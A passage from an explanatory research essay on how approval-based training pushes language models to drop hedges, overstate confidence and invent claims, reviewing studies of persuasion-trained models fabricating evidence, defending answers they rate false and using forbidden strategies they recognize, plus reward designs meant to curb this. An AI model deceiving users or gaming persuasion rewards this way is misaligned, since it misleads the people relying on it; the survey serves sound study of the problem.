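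| Social media, Llama, choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

False claims became more common in most runs, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. But the changes in accuracy were not closely tied to success. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers, while Llama's social media posts became more accurate and attracted more readers.

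El and Zou also tested one of the Llama sales models on people, who preferred its pitches to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. That closely matches the simulated customers' choices, which makes the simulation more credible for sales. The researchers checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content, but not for how confident they sounded. In one example, a trained model invented the detail that a watch case is made of silicone, which the product description never mentions. Its pitch sounded confident, but so did the untrained model's pitch for the same product.

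### Approval or correctness

Even if hedges did disappear during training, approval might not be the cause. Developers also train models on questions with checkable answers, and often give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai and colleagues have argued that this kind of grading also encourages models to guess, because a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never does.

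The two explanations predict different changes in wording. Training on correctness should make "I don't know" rarer. But a grader that looks only at the answer scores hedged and unhedged versions alike, so the model has no reason to drop "maybe" unless the grader treats hedged answers as non-answers. Training on approval should make both rarer if users dislike hedges. An experimenter could test this by training two copies of a model, one on each reward, and counting how often each copy says "I don't know" and how often it hedges.

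Wen and colleagues ran something close to the first half of that experiment. They trained further copies of their models on correctness alone and had raters judge the answers to a sample of 160 questions. Raters approved these models' wrong answers far less often than those of the models trained on the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the model's arguments stayed unconvincing, and raters often chose "I'm not sure". This suggests that the imperfect rewards made the errors persuasive. But the reading model always had to pick one of two answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether grading on correctness discourages a model from admitting ignorance.

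The simulated shop gives stronger evidence against the rival explanation in at least one case. When the assistant knew that a product lacked a feature, training still increased false claims that the feature was present from 11.8% to 67.9% of replies. A reward for correctness would have penalized those claims. In the more ordinary case, where a model has a reasonable guess and leaves out its doubt, either reward could plausibly be the cause, and a developer who uses both can't tell from the finished model which one removed the hedge.

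## Whether the model still knows what it overstates

The results from the simulated shop suggested decoupling, meaning that a model's internal confidence is still informative but its wording doesn't reflect it. But training could also make the internal confidence itself less accurate, leaving the model less able to tell what it knows from what it is guessing.

### Three models that sound the same

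The earlier hypothetical model gets 90% of easy questions right and 40% of hard ones. If, after training, it answers all of them without hedging, its internal confidence might look like any row of this table.

| Model | Internal confidence, easy questions | Internal confidence, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 90% | 40% |
| Inflated | 99% | 80% |
| Flattened | 90% | 90% |

A rule that adds a hedge whenever internal confidence is below 70% would hedge the answers to exactly the hard questions in the decoupled model. The rule would miss all of them in the inflated model, but a developer with an answer key could find that 80% confidence corresponds to 40% accuracy and raise the cutoff. No cutoff would help the flattened model, because its internal confidence no longer differs between easy and hard questions.

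Calibration error can't distinguish inflation from flattening. The best-known measurement is in OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023). On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects, OpenAI compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options with how often those options were right. The expected calibration error rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training, which included RLHF, to 7.4 afterwards.

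So post-training damaged GPT-4's internal estimate, at least by this measure, but the damage may have been easy to reverse. If training cubed the odds of every answer on a set of two-option questions, a 60% confidence would become 77%, 70% would become 93%, and 90% would become 99.9%. Calibration would be much worse, but the answers would stay in the same order of confidence, and taking the cube root of the odds would restore the original figures. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, works similarly. It uses questions with known answers to find a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme.

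### How the measures can mislead

Whether a model's internal confidence appears to survive training depends partly on how researchers measure it. Token probabilities are easiest to interpret when the answer is a single letter. In ordinary prose, they also reflect phrasing. A model might be certain that Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania and still give a low probability to "It's Nouakchott", because it could equally have written "The capital is Nouakchott." In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in each reply. After they fine-tuned one model, its replies became shorter and this average rose in 10 of 13 comparisons. They interpret this as a general change in how the model writes.

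Sampling many answers avoids the problem of phrasing, because researchers compare what the answers mean. Another language model usually judges whether two answers conflict. Yona and colleagues checked their judge on 100 examples, and its confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on their own labels. But a model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it 20 times out of 20. Training that narrows a model's range of replies can also make its samples agree more often, without giving it better grounds for confidence.

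The choice of measure also affects how large the mismatch with wording appears. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used sampling for its main experiments because other measures had matched the wording poorly in early tests. Those measures would presumably have shown a larger mismatch.

Asking a model whether an answer is true or false separates judging the answer from writing it, but this doesn't work on every model. In one set of scenarios, Asad and colleagues found that Zhipu's GLM-4.7-Flash gave "true" an average probability of 0.89 for its deceptive answers and 0.93 for its other answers. When they asked the model to rate the answers in words, the averages were 0.56 and 0.81. They couldn't use the true-or-false measure with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B because it gave almost no probability to either word.

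A confidence rating is the simplest measure because it doesn't require access to probabilities. But the model writes the rating as text, just as it writes the answer, so training can inflate it, as the experiments by Leng and colleagues suggest. A rating is most informative when it contradicts the answer's wording.

### How closely wording follows internal confidence

Yona and colleagues compare models by sorting answers into ten bands of internal confidence, averaging the faithfulness score within each band, and weighting the bands equally. A model that states everything as certain scores about 0.5, because its wording matches its internal confidence in the high bands but not in the low ones. In 2024, five models from Google and OpenAI scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, and none of them hedged. When the prompt asked for hedges, the best score rose to 0.70, but the models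 often hedged answers they were confident about.

A model that worded every answer to suggest a 50% chance of being correct would score 0.75 under the formula, although its wording would carry no information. A higher score can therefore result from more hedging alone. Correlation is a better test of decoupling because it measures whether the wording becomes more confident when the model does.

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) measured the correlation between how assertive GPT-4 sounded and its stated certainty, using political statements that fact-checkers had already assessed. GPT-4 judged whether each statement was true, explained why, and rated its own certainty. A second model, trained on people's ratings of 800 texts, scored how assertive the explanations sounded. The correlation was 0.3.

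In a follow-up survey of 467 Americans, that correlation was only about 0.05. The lower figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because the researchers had also asked a model to write a more assertive and a less assertive version of each explanation. Much of the variation in tone therefore came from their instructions and couldn't have reflected the model's certainty. Their measure of certainty was also a rating, though they rescaled it to fit known answers.

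Liu, Yona and colleagues tested 16 models, including some at different stages of training, on ten sets of questions. The table gives the faithfulness score with an ordinary prompt and with the best of several prompts asking the model to express doubt. The last column gives the correlation between how decisive a model's answers sounded and its internal confidence, based on averages for whole sets of questions.

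| Model and stage of training | Ordinary prompt | Best prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after post-training | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after post-training | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after example replies | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
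| Tulu 3 8B, after training on checkable answers | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Liu, Yona and colleagues emphasize the best-prompt scores, which improved with post-training. They suggest that reinforcement learning may help models follow instructions to express doubt. The correlations are less encouraging. The link between wording and internal confidence disappeared during post-training in Llama, and at the DPO stage in Tulu. We would expect this if preference training separated a model's wording from its internal confidence. However, Qwen showed no clear link to begin with, and a correlation between averages can miss how wording and confidence vary from one answer to the next.

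A model might use each hedge consistently, so that its "perhaps" reliably means 80%, and users could then learn what its hedges mean. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this idea on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence across sentences where it used that hedge, then checked how well this average predicted its internal confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

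For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same set and by 0.26 on questions from other sets. Different hedges also corresponded to similar levels of confidence. Most models ranked their hedges fairly consistently from one set to the next, but this was partly because the rankings included unhedged statements. Without those, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, whether an answer contains a hedge is a more dependable signal than which hedge it contains. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extends such measurements to the long reasoning that newer models write before answering.

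### Defending answers that the model rates as false

Asad and colleagues looked for decoupling in deceptive answers by having models rate each answer in two ways. *Belief* is how likely the answer is to be factually correct. *Commitment* is how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged, based on how coherent and persuasive its reasoning was, whether or not the answer was true. The models chose each rating from ten phrases, which the researchers converted to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95. The gap is commitment minus belief.

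They tested GLM, GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 100 ethical dilemmas, 300 scenarios that put pressure on the model to mislead someone, and 334 items from MASK, a test of honesty. Each model worked under five different instructions:

- **Neutral:** reason step by step to an answer.
- **Persuasive:** give the correct answer as confidently and persuasively as possible.
- **Plain falsehood:** give an incorrect answer without making it sound authoritative.
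- **Credible falsehood:** give an incorrect answer that appears honest.
- **Inflated falsehood:** do the same with maximum certainty, and report the highest confidence that the model can justify.

GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, read each answer and the reasoning behind it, but not the ratings, and flagged deceptive answers. The table shows average commitment and belief for the flagged answers on MASK.

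| Instruction | Qwen | GPT-OSS | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain falsehood | 0.35 and 0.08 | 0.29 and 0.06 | 0.34 and 0.09 |
| Credible falsehood | 0.44 and 0.08 | 0.52 and 0.05 | 0.38 and 0.09 |
| Inflated falsehood | 0.70 and 0.06 | 0.67 and 0.05 | 0.59 and 0.11 |

Across all three tests, moving from plain to credible falsehoods raised commitment in eight of nine comparisons, while belief changed by at most 0.03. The jump under the inflated instruction is less surprising, because that instruction asked for a high confidence rating and the models' form labelled commitment "Confidence" and belief "Truth Confidence".

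The gap also appeared when nobody had asked for a falsehood. Qwen and GLM gave many deceptive answers under the neutral and persuasive instructions, and their commitment to those answers exceeded their belief in all eight comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.31. For answers that weren't flagged as deceptive, belief was higher in all eight. GPT-OSS gave too few deceptive answers for a clear comparison.

Persuasive delivery sometimes raised belief too, though. In the pressure scenarios, the persuasive instruction raised Qwen's commitment to deceptive answers by 0.17 and its belief by 0.07. On MASK, it raised belief slightly more than commitment (0.12 against 0.11). The two ratings separated most clearly when the model had instructions to lie.

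Fine-tuning had a similar effect, even though the training didn't mention confidence. The researchers trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 dilemmas, each paired with the unethical choice. Under the neutral instruction, its commitment to deceptive answers rose by about 0.10 in the pressure scenarios and on MASK, while belief barely changed. In the pressure scenarios, the share of deceptive answers in the top two commitment categories rose from 5% to 40%. When the researchers showed the model its own deceptive answers and reasoning, it still classified at least 95% of them as deceptive. The model had become more ready to defend deceptive answers but could still recognize them. However, this training used examples rather than user approval.

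A model might report low belief in a false answer only because it was told to be wrong. To check, the researchers showed each model its answers again in a new conversation, without the original instruction. Qwen and GPT-OSS still rated their false answers to the dilemmas at about 0.05. Under the neutral instruction, Qwen and GLM rated their deceptive answers between 0.16 and 0.56 on average, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for their other answers. The models' ratings therefore still showed doubt that their answers left out.

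A low rating is harder to interpret when an answer can't be true or false. In one scenario, Qwen had to advertise a counterfeit luxury product so that customers would think it was real. It recommended describing the product's luxurious look without naming a brand, and rated this advice "almost certainly incorrect". The rating may reflect a judgement that the advice was wrong to give, rather than doubt about a fact.

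Students compared pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt, one from the original Qwen and one from the fine-tuned version, and chose the one more likely to influence their own thinking. Excluding ties, they picked the answer with higher commitment in 37 of 47 comparisons (79%). The two answers also differed in content, so commitment may not explain the students' choices. Commitment is also only a rough guide to expressed confidence, since in a separate task it had a correlation of only 0.32 with how confident an answer sounded to readers.

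### Losing track of what is invented

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that training can damage self-assessment too. The researchers built a courtroom game from 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen3 model, with four or eight billion parameters, played the prosecutor. It had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a simulated juror, played by a larger Qwen model, that the defendant was guilty. After each turn, the juror gave a probability of guilt. The reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

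The prosecutor's prompt included an instruction to be honest. But the juror couldn't see the evidence list and had instructions to treat any evidence the prosecutor revealed as true, so inventing evidence was very unlikely to backfire. With a stubborn juror, who began at a 10% probability of guilt, 100 steps of training raised the smaller model's average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In one theft case, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that wasn't in the evidence and a "surveillance video" from a pub, although the trial was held before 1914, when surveillance video didn't exist.

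Fabrication also increased in two settings the models weren't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. Wei and colleagues then examined 8,800 games to see which of 42 persuasion strategies were associated with larger gains, after adjusting for the case and the prompt. Distorting evidence, inventing it, and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest associations. Logical argument was also associated with larger gains, so the reward didn't specifically favor dishonesty, but it didn't penalize it either.

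To test whether the models recognized claims they had made up, the researchers collected 100 such claims each from the start, middle and end of training. They then had the models from all three points judge every claim, using two kinds of question.

For the *direct question*, the model saw the case background, the evidence list and the claim, and was asked whether the claim was a true fact about the case. One claim, from the trial of Francis Smith, who killed a man during a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804, was that no one had reported seeing a phantom on the night of January 3rd. The *in-role question* replayed the game up to the turn before the fabrication. The judge then interrupted to ask about the same claim, and the prompt required a truthful answer for the court record.

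When asked directly, the models often failed to admit that the claims were false, which suggests that they weren't only deceiving the juror. Models from later in training also accepted more of the same fabrications as true. Since the claim, the evidence and the question were identical, training must have changed how the model judged them. The models made more errors in role, so the pressure to persuade seems to have made them worse at recognizing fabrications. Wei and colleagues conclude that the fabrications came from both deception and a failure to recognize invented claims.

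The model may instead have become readier to answer "true". Every claim in this test was false, so that change would look like a lost ability to judge. Testing the model on real evidence as well would help separate the two explanations. The claims invented later in training were also easier to spot, so although the final model was a worse judge, it didn't necessarily miss more of its own inventions than the original model missed of its own.

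### What each fault needs

If a model is decoupled, a developer can repair its wording using information the model already has. Liu, Yona and colleagues did this with prompts alone. They had a language model write instructions that told other models to reflect on how sure they were and to express that in their answers. This improved faithfulness scores by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time over those produced by simply asking for hedges. The human judgements are a useful second check because the score can reward hedging everything.

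Methods designed to make a model's confidence match its accuracy didn't reliably fix its wording. On questions about little-known people and things, two of them lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21.

If a model's internal confidence estimate is damaged, a developer needs information from outside the model. A model that is about equally confident on easy and hard questions could hedge exactly in line with that confidence and still fail to warn users about the hard ones. The developer would have to retrain the estimate on known answers or check claims against evidence. The original model could also help check claims, since Wei and colleagues found that earlier versions were better at recognizing the same fabrications.

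Their attempted fixes show that correcting the model's estimate doesn't correct what it says. They trained the prosecutor to separate real evidence from fabricated claims, some of which were real items with one detail changed. It learned to do this almost perfectly, but it used almost as many manipulative or dishonest strategies in the games as before. Listing forbidden strategies in the prompt and training on examples of honest persuasion both helped at first, but much of the benefit faded once training again rewarded the model only for swaying the juror. Some models correctly identified the forbidden strategies in their reasoning and then used them anyway.

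Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden strategy that an AI judge detected. After 200 steps, this cut the number of forbidden strategies per game by more than half in both models. Starting from honest examples written by GPT-5.4 mini, a stronger model, increased the reductions to 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one. The penalized models were less persuasive than those trained without a penalty, and they weren't significantly better at recognizing fabrications.

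The penalty reduced coercive strategies more than dishonest ones. This may be partly because it was the same size however many times the model used a strategy. Inventing six facts drew no larger a penalty than inventing one, and inventing evidence still increased the model's net reward whenever it raised the juror's probability of guilt by more than 30 percentage points.

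## Rewards that keep confident wording tied to knowledge

The argument's fourth premise is that nothing else in the reward penalizes confident errors enough. A developer can make this premise false by changing the reward. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, nearly all of which require knowing the right answer during training.

### Counting acceptance only when the answer is right

The simplest change is to keep rewarding acceptance but check the answer first. An accepted right answer earns one point, an accepted wrong answer loses c points, and an ignored answer earns nothing. If p is again the chance that the answer is right and a(s) is the share of answers in style s that users accept, the expected reward is

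a(s) × [p − c(1 − p)].

Users accept assertive answers more often, so the assertive style earns more whenever the part in brackets is positive, which means

p > c/(1 + c).

If c is 3, the threshold is 0.75. Suppose, as before, that users accept 90% of assertive answers and 60% of hedged ones. An answer with a 90% chance of being right then earns 0.54 points in the assertive style and 0.36 in the hedged style. At a 40% chance, the figures are −1.26 and −0.84, so hedging is better.

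This is the earlier reward with every error caught and L equal to 1 + c. The developer compares each answer with a key instead of relying on users to notice mistakes. The developer can also choose the threshold by setting the penalty. A one-point penalty puts the threshold at 50%, and a nine-point penalty puts it at 90%.

Under this reward, a hedge can only limit a loss. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, went further and counted it as a success when a listener rejects a wrong answer. They had one language model, the speaker, answer questions and another, the listener, accept or reject the answers. They then ranked the possible outcomes:

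1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one (equally good).
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

The ranking contains no explicit penalty, but it implies a threshold above 50%. For example, if the best outcomes earn one point, the middle one half a point and the worst none, the speaker benefits from having its answer accepted only when that answer is more than two-thirds likely to be right.

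The speaker, Mistral-7B, wrote ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The researchers instructed the listener to ignore its own knowledge, but it did not do so reliably, so they removed the answer from each reply. For a question about Mauritania, the listener might see only "I'm not sure, maybe it's" followed by a placeholder, and would have to judge the reply by its phrasing. The researchers then used DPO to train the speaker on about 14,000 pairs of better and worse replies.

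The researchers also tested the trained model on people. Five annotators accepted or rejected answers to 100 trivia questions, and were told the answers came from a teammate. On questions they couldn't already answer, the annotators accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, and almost the same number of right answers (31 and 30). The group was small, but the drop in accepted errors was statistically significant.

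Part of the improvement may come from refusals. In a larger automated test, the trained model declined to answer about 25% of questions, up from under 1% for the original model. The original model had done much worse than usual on those questions, so the trained model was mostly declining the right ones.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained a version to prefer right answers to wrong ones without taking the listener into account. They measured how often the listener rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. For Mistral, training on correctness alone raised this figure from 0.54 to 0.58, while training with the listener raised it to 0.74. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewarding how the wording affected the listener.

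### Scoring a stated probability

Accepting or rejecting an answer is an all-or-nothing judgement, but confidence comes in degrees. A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring stated probabilities that gives the best expected score to someone who reports the true probability. Weather forecasters and statisticians have long used one called the Brier score. If q is the stated confidence, and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is

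(q − a)².

Suppose the true chance of being right is p. With probability p the penalty is (1 − q)², and otherwise it is q². The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the last term, and the squared term is zero only when q equals p. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.24 for saying 60%, 0.25 for saying 50%, and 0.40 for saying 100%.

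The squaring is necessary because, if the penalty were just the distance between q and a, the same person would expect to lose 0.48 by saying 60% and only 0.40 by saying 100%. The adjusted reward used by Leng and colleagues has this fault because it changes linearly with stated confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier score with a point for being right, in a method they call RLCR. The model reasons, gives an answer and states its confidence as a number. Its reward is

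a − (q − a)².

A right answer earns 1 point if the model states 100% confidence and 0.84 if it states 60%. A wrong answer loses 1 point at 100% and 0.36 at 60%. If the model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

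Another standard scoring rule, the logarithmic score, would fail here. It is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports it honestly would average half a point for correctness and a logarithmic penalty of 0.69, for a total of −0.19. It could instead score zero by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed one point.

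Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often lack information it needed. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training that rewards correctness. Its last column gives the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

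| Questions and training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer rated above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets, before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other sets, correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

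RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The last column shows that the model didn't do this by saying 62% every time, which would also give a low calibration error. In a separate run on mathematics problems, the error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with training on correctness alone. The improvement was smaller on the six sets that the model hadn't trained on, where its stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average.

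RLCR also penalizes a model that accurately reports its own confidence when that confidence is too high, because the reward compares the stated number with whether the answer was correct.

However, RLCR rewards only the confidence number, which appears in a separate field, and not the answer's wording. A model could write "The capital is Nouakchott" and put 60% in the confidence field. If the product didn't display that field, users would see the answer with no sign of doubt. Better numbers don't necessarily lead to better wording, either. Two calibration methods that Liu, Yona and colleagues tested made GPT-4o mini's wording less faithful to its confidence.

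### Scoring what readers come to believe

A developer can reward a model for its prose by scoring the beliefs a reader forms from it. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) had a model write a paragraph on a topic, then asked a reader a related question. Using only the paragraph, the reader assigned a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer.

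Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right that the capital is Nouakchott, and the only alternative is Nouadhibou. If its paragraph leads the reader to split the probability 60–40 in favor of Nouakchott, the expected reward under the logarithmic score is −0.67. If more assertive wording leads the reader to a 95–5 split, the expected reward falls to −1.23. In this setting, the model can't improve its score with an absurd answer, because leaving out the most likely city would only make the reader less likely to favor the right one.

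Band and colleagues first had to teach Llama 2 7B to express doubt at all. They sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had a stronger model merge them into one, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared more often. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one answer and 5% gave another, the merged paragraph would express high confidence in the first. They trained Llama on these merged paragraphs, then applied the reward, using language models instead of human readers to save money.

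People who read the resulting paragraphs on trivia topics made much better calibrated forecasts than people who read paragraphs from a version trained only to be factually correct, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions.

It also carried over to biographies of 500 people, a task the model hadn't been trained on. In a paragraph on Rory Byrne, a designer of Formula One cars, the model stated 75% confidence that he had been chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren. It expressed another doubt in words, saying it was uncertain whether he came from Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African, so the uncertainty was appropriate, but both suggested countries were wrong. Band and colleagues also noticed that the model tended to make less precise claims, which are easier to get right. A developer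 using this reward would need questions detailed enough that vague paragraphs score badly.

The method depends on how well the simulated reader represents real ones. If the simulated reader takes "probably" to mean 60% and a user takes it to mean 80%, the model's wording will mislead that user even though it received a good reward. Stating percentages in the text reduces this problem but makes the prose sound somewhat less natural.

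### Asking for feedback after the consequences

Another approach still uses people's ratings but collects them later. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tested this in a simulated online shop like the one described earlier. Ordinary training used the customer's rating at the end of the chat. In the alternative, called hindsight simulation, the rating came after a language model had simulated the purchase and what the customer would discover afterwards.

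A customer who believes a chatbot's false claim about a television's 8K resolution will be pleased when the chat ends but disappointed when the television arrives. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product, so exaggeration can't improve it. In the earlier formula, hindsight raises d, the share of errors people catch.

Liang and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3-8B each way and tested both with 200 people. Each participant needed a product that met a given requirement. They asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The benefit score was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, with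 the maximum for the lowest price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who used the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. Yet right after the chat, they rated it about as highly as the other group rated theirs. A developer looking only at these ratings would have had almost no sign that anything was wrong.

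The experiment measured false claims and their results, so it can't show whether hindsight restores hedging. The chatbot usually knew whether a product had a feature, so an honest answer could often be definite. The results also came from a shop where every outcome was clear within minutes. A simulation of how a mortgage decision turns out over many years could easily be wrong.

### Why grading on correctness still rewards guessing

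A developer could grade answers against an answer key instead of by user approval. This would stop rewarding a confident tone, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading usually still rewards guessing. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", which earns nothing.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. It guessed for the same reason a student guesses at every question on an exam, which is that a guess might earn credit and a blank answer won't.

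The tests that developers use to compare their models have the same problem. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a reply containing invented facts. They argue that adding a few tests for invented facts won't help much while the main tests reward guessing.

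"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. This is the earlier threshold calculation in reverse, with the penalty worked out from the target. A target of 75% requires a penalty of three points (the paper's example gives two, which doesn't match its formula). Stating the target lets a model adjust how cautious it is, which it couldn't do reliably if the penalty were hidden.

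The proposal covers whether a model answers, but not how it words the answer. If users preferred plain answers and the developer also rewarded approval, training would still favor plain answers on every question above the target.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent company that compares AI models, already penalizes wrong answers. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and scores zero for declining to answer, so by the c/(1 + c) rule it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't get right, including those it answered partially or not at all.

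In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% at its high reasoning setting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On questions it couldn't answer correctly, Argon almost always declined to answer, while Astra gave a wrong answer more often than not.

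A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest overall score, 67, and answered 79% of questions correctly at maximum effort. Those figures imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered, for a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Fable would therefore give users few wrong answers overall, but it would often give one when it couldn't answer a question correctly.

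The rate can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier set of questions. This shows that capable models needn't guess whenever they lack an answer. But Artificial Analysis doesn't know what rewards the developers used, so the figures can't show which kind of training reduces guessing.

The test is also an example of what Kalai and colleagues recommend, because it affects a prominent ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists it among the nine tests in the company's overall index. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis attributed that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations. Such gains give other developers a reason to discourage guessing too.

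None of these figures measures confident wording. The rate's definition doesn't distinguish a wrong answer stated flatly from the same answer given with a clear warning. A high rate could also come from honest overconfidence. Artificial Analysis has a separate test of how models communicate.

### When there is no answer key

All of these rewards need a way to check whether an answer was right. This is possible for trivia, mathematics and the features of a television, but not for much of what people ask chatbots, such as whether to leave a job or forgive a friend. Even when people later learn how a decision turned out, that one outcome is weak evidence of whether the advice was good, since a good decision can turn out badly.

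Developers can still use substitutes, such as removing a reward model's penalty for hedges, as Fein and colleagues did, or subtracting points for dishonest strategies, as Wei and colleagues did. But these substitutes don't show how sure the model should be. Many replies also mix facts with judgements. A reply about pensions might state a tax rate, which a developer can check, and then recommend a plan. If the reward covered only the tax rate, the model could learn to hedge the rate carefully and still present the recommendation as certain.

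### What a developer gives up

A reward tied to correctness can also lower a model's approval from users. In the human test of LACIE, annotators accepted 63 of the original model's 79 answers but only 47 of the trained model's 78. Nearly all of the drop was in acceptances of wrong answers, so users were better off. But a company that tracked only acceptance would have seen the rate fall from 80% to 60%.

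The tone could put users off, too. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the LACIE model said it was 100% confident and added "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people might not want to work with such a teammate. The shop experiment is more encouraging, since the honest chatbot's immediate ratings were only 0.05 points lower.

Developers are therefore likely to combine a reward for accuracy with one for approval. Suppose a developer uses the Brier score and adds a bonus of b × q, because users approve more of answers that sound surer. The expected reward is then highest at

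q = p + b/2.

With a bonus of 0.2, the model would overstate its confidence by ten percentage points, so a 60% guess would sound like 70%. Users could learn to correct for that, except that every answer with at least a 90% chance of being right would sound certain. With a bonus of 1, every answer with at least a 50% chance would sound certain. With a bonus of 2 or more, all answers would sound certain, and the Brier score would no longer tie the model's wording to its knowledge.

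## How operators tune assertiveness, and what rules and laws allow

Even if a developer designs its rewards well, the company that deploys the model can change how it sounds. Most companies that offer a chatbot pay a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic for access to a model and adapt it to their own product, often to sell something.

### What an operator can change

The easiest way to change a model's tone is with a *system prompt*, instructions that the operator gives the model before every conversation and that users normally can't see. Adding "Answer in short, direct sentences" takes a minute and affects every customer. Operators can also fine-tune the model on example replies.

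Operators can also have a reward model, trained to predict what will persuade the user, pick the best of several drafts. This works even if the operator has no access to the inner workings of the model that writes the drafts.

Operators can also run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to differently worded versions of a chatbot and keep the version with the best results. If they judge results by sales, they may never learn why the winning version sold more.

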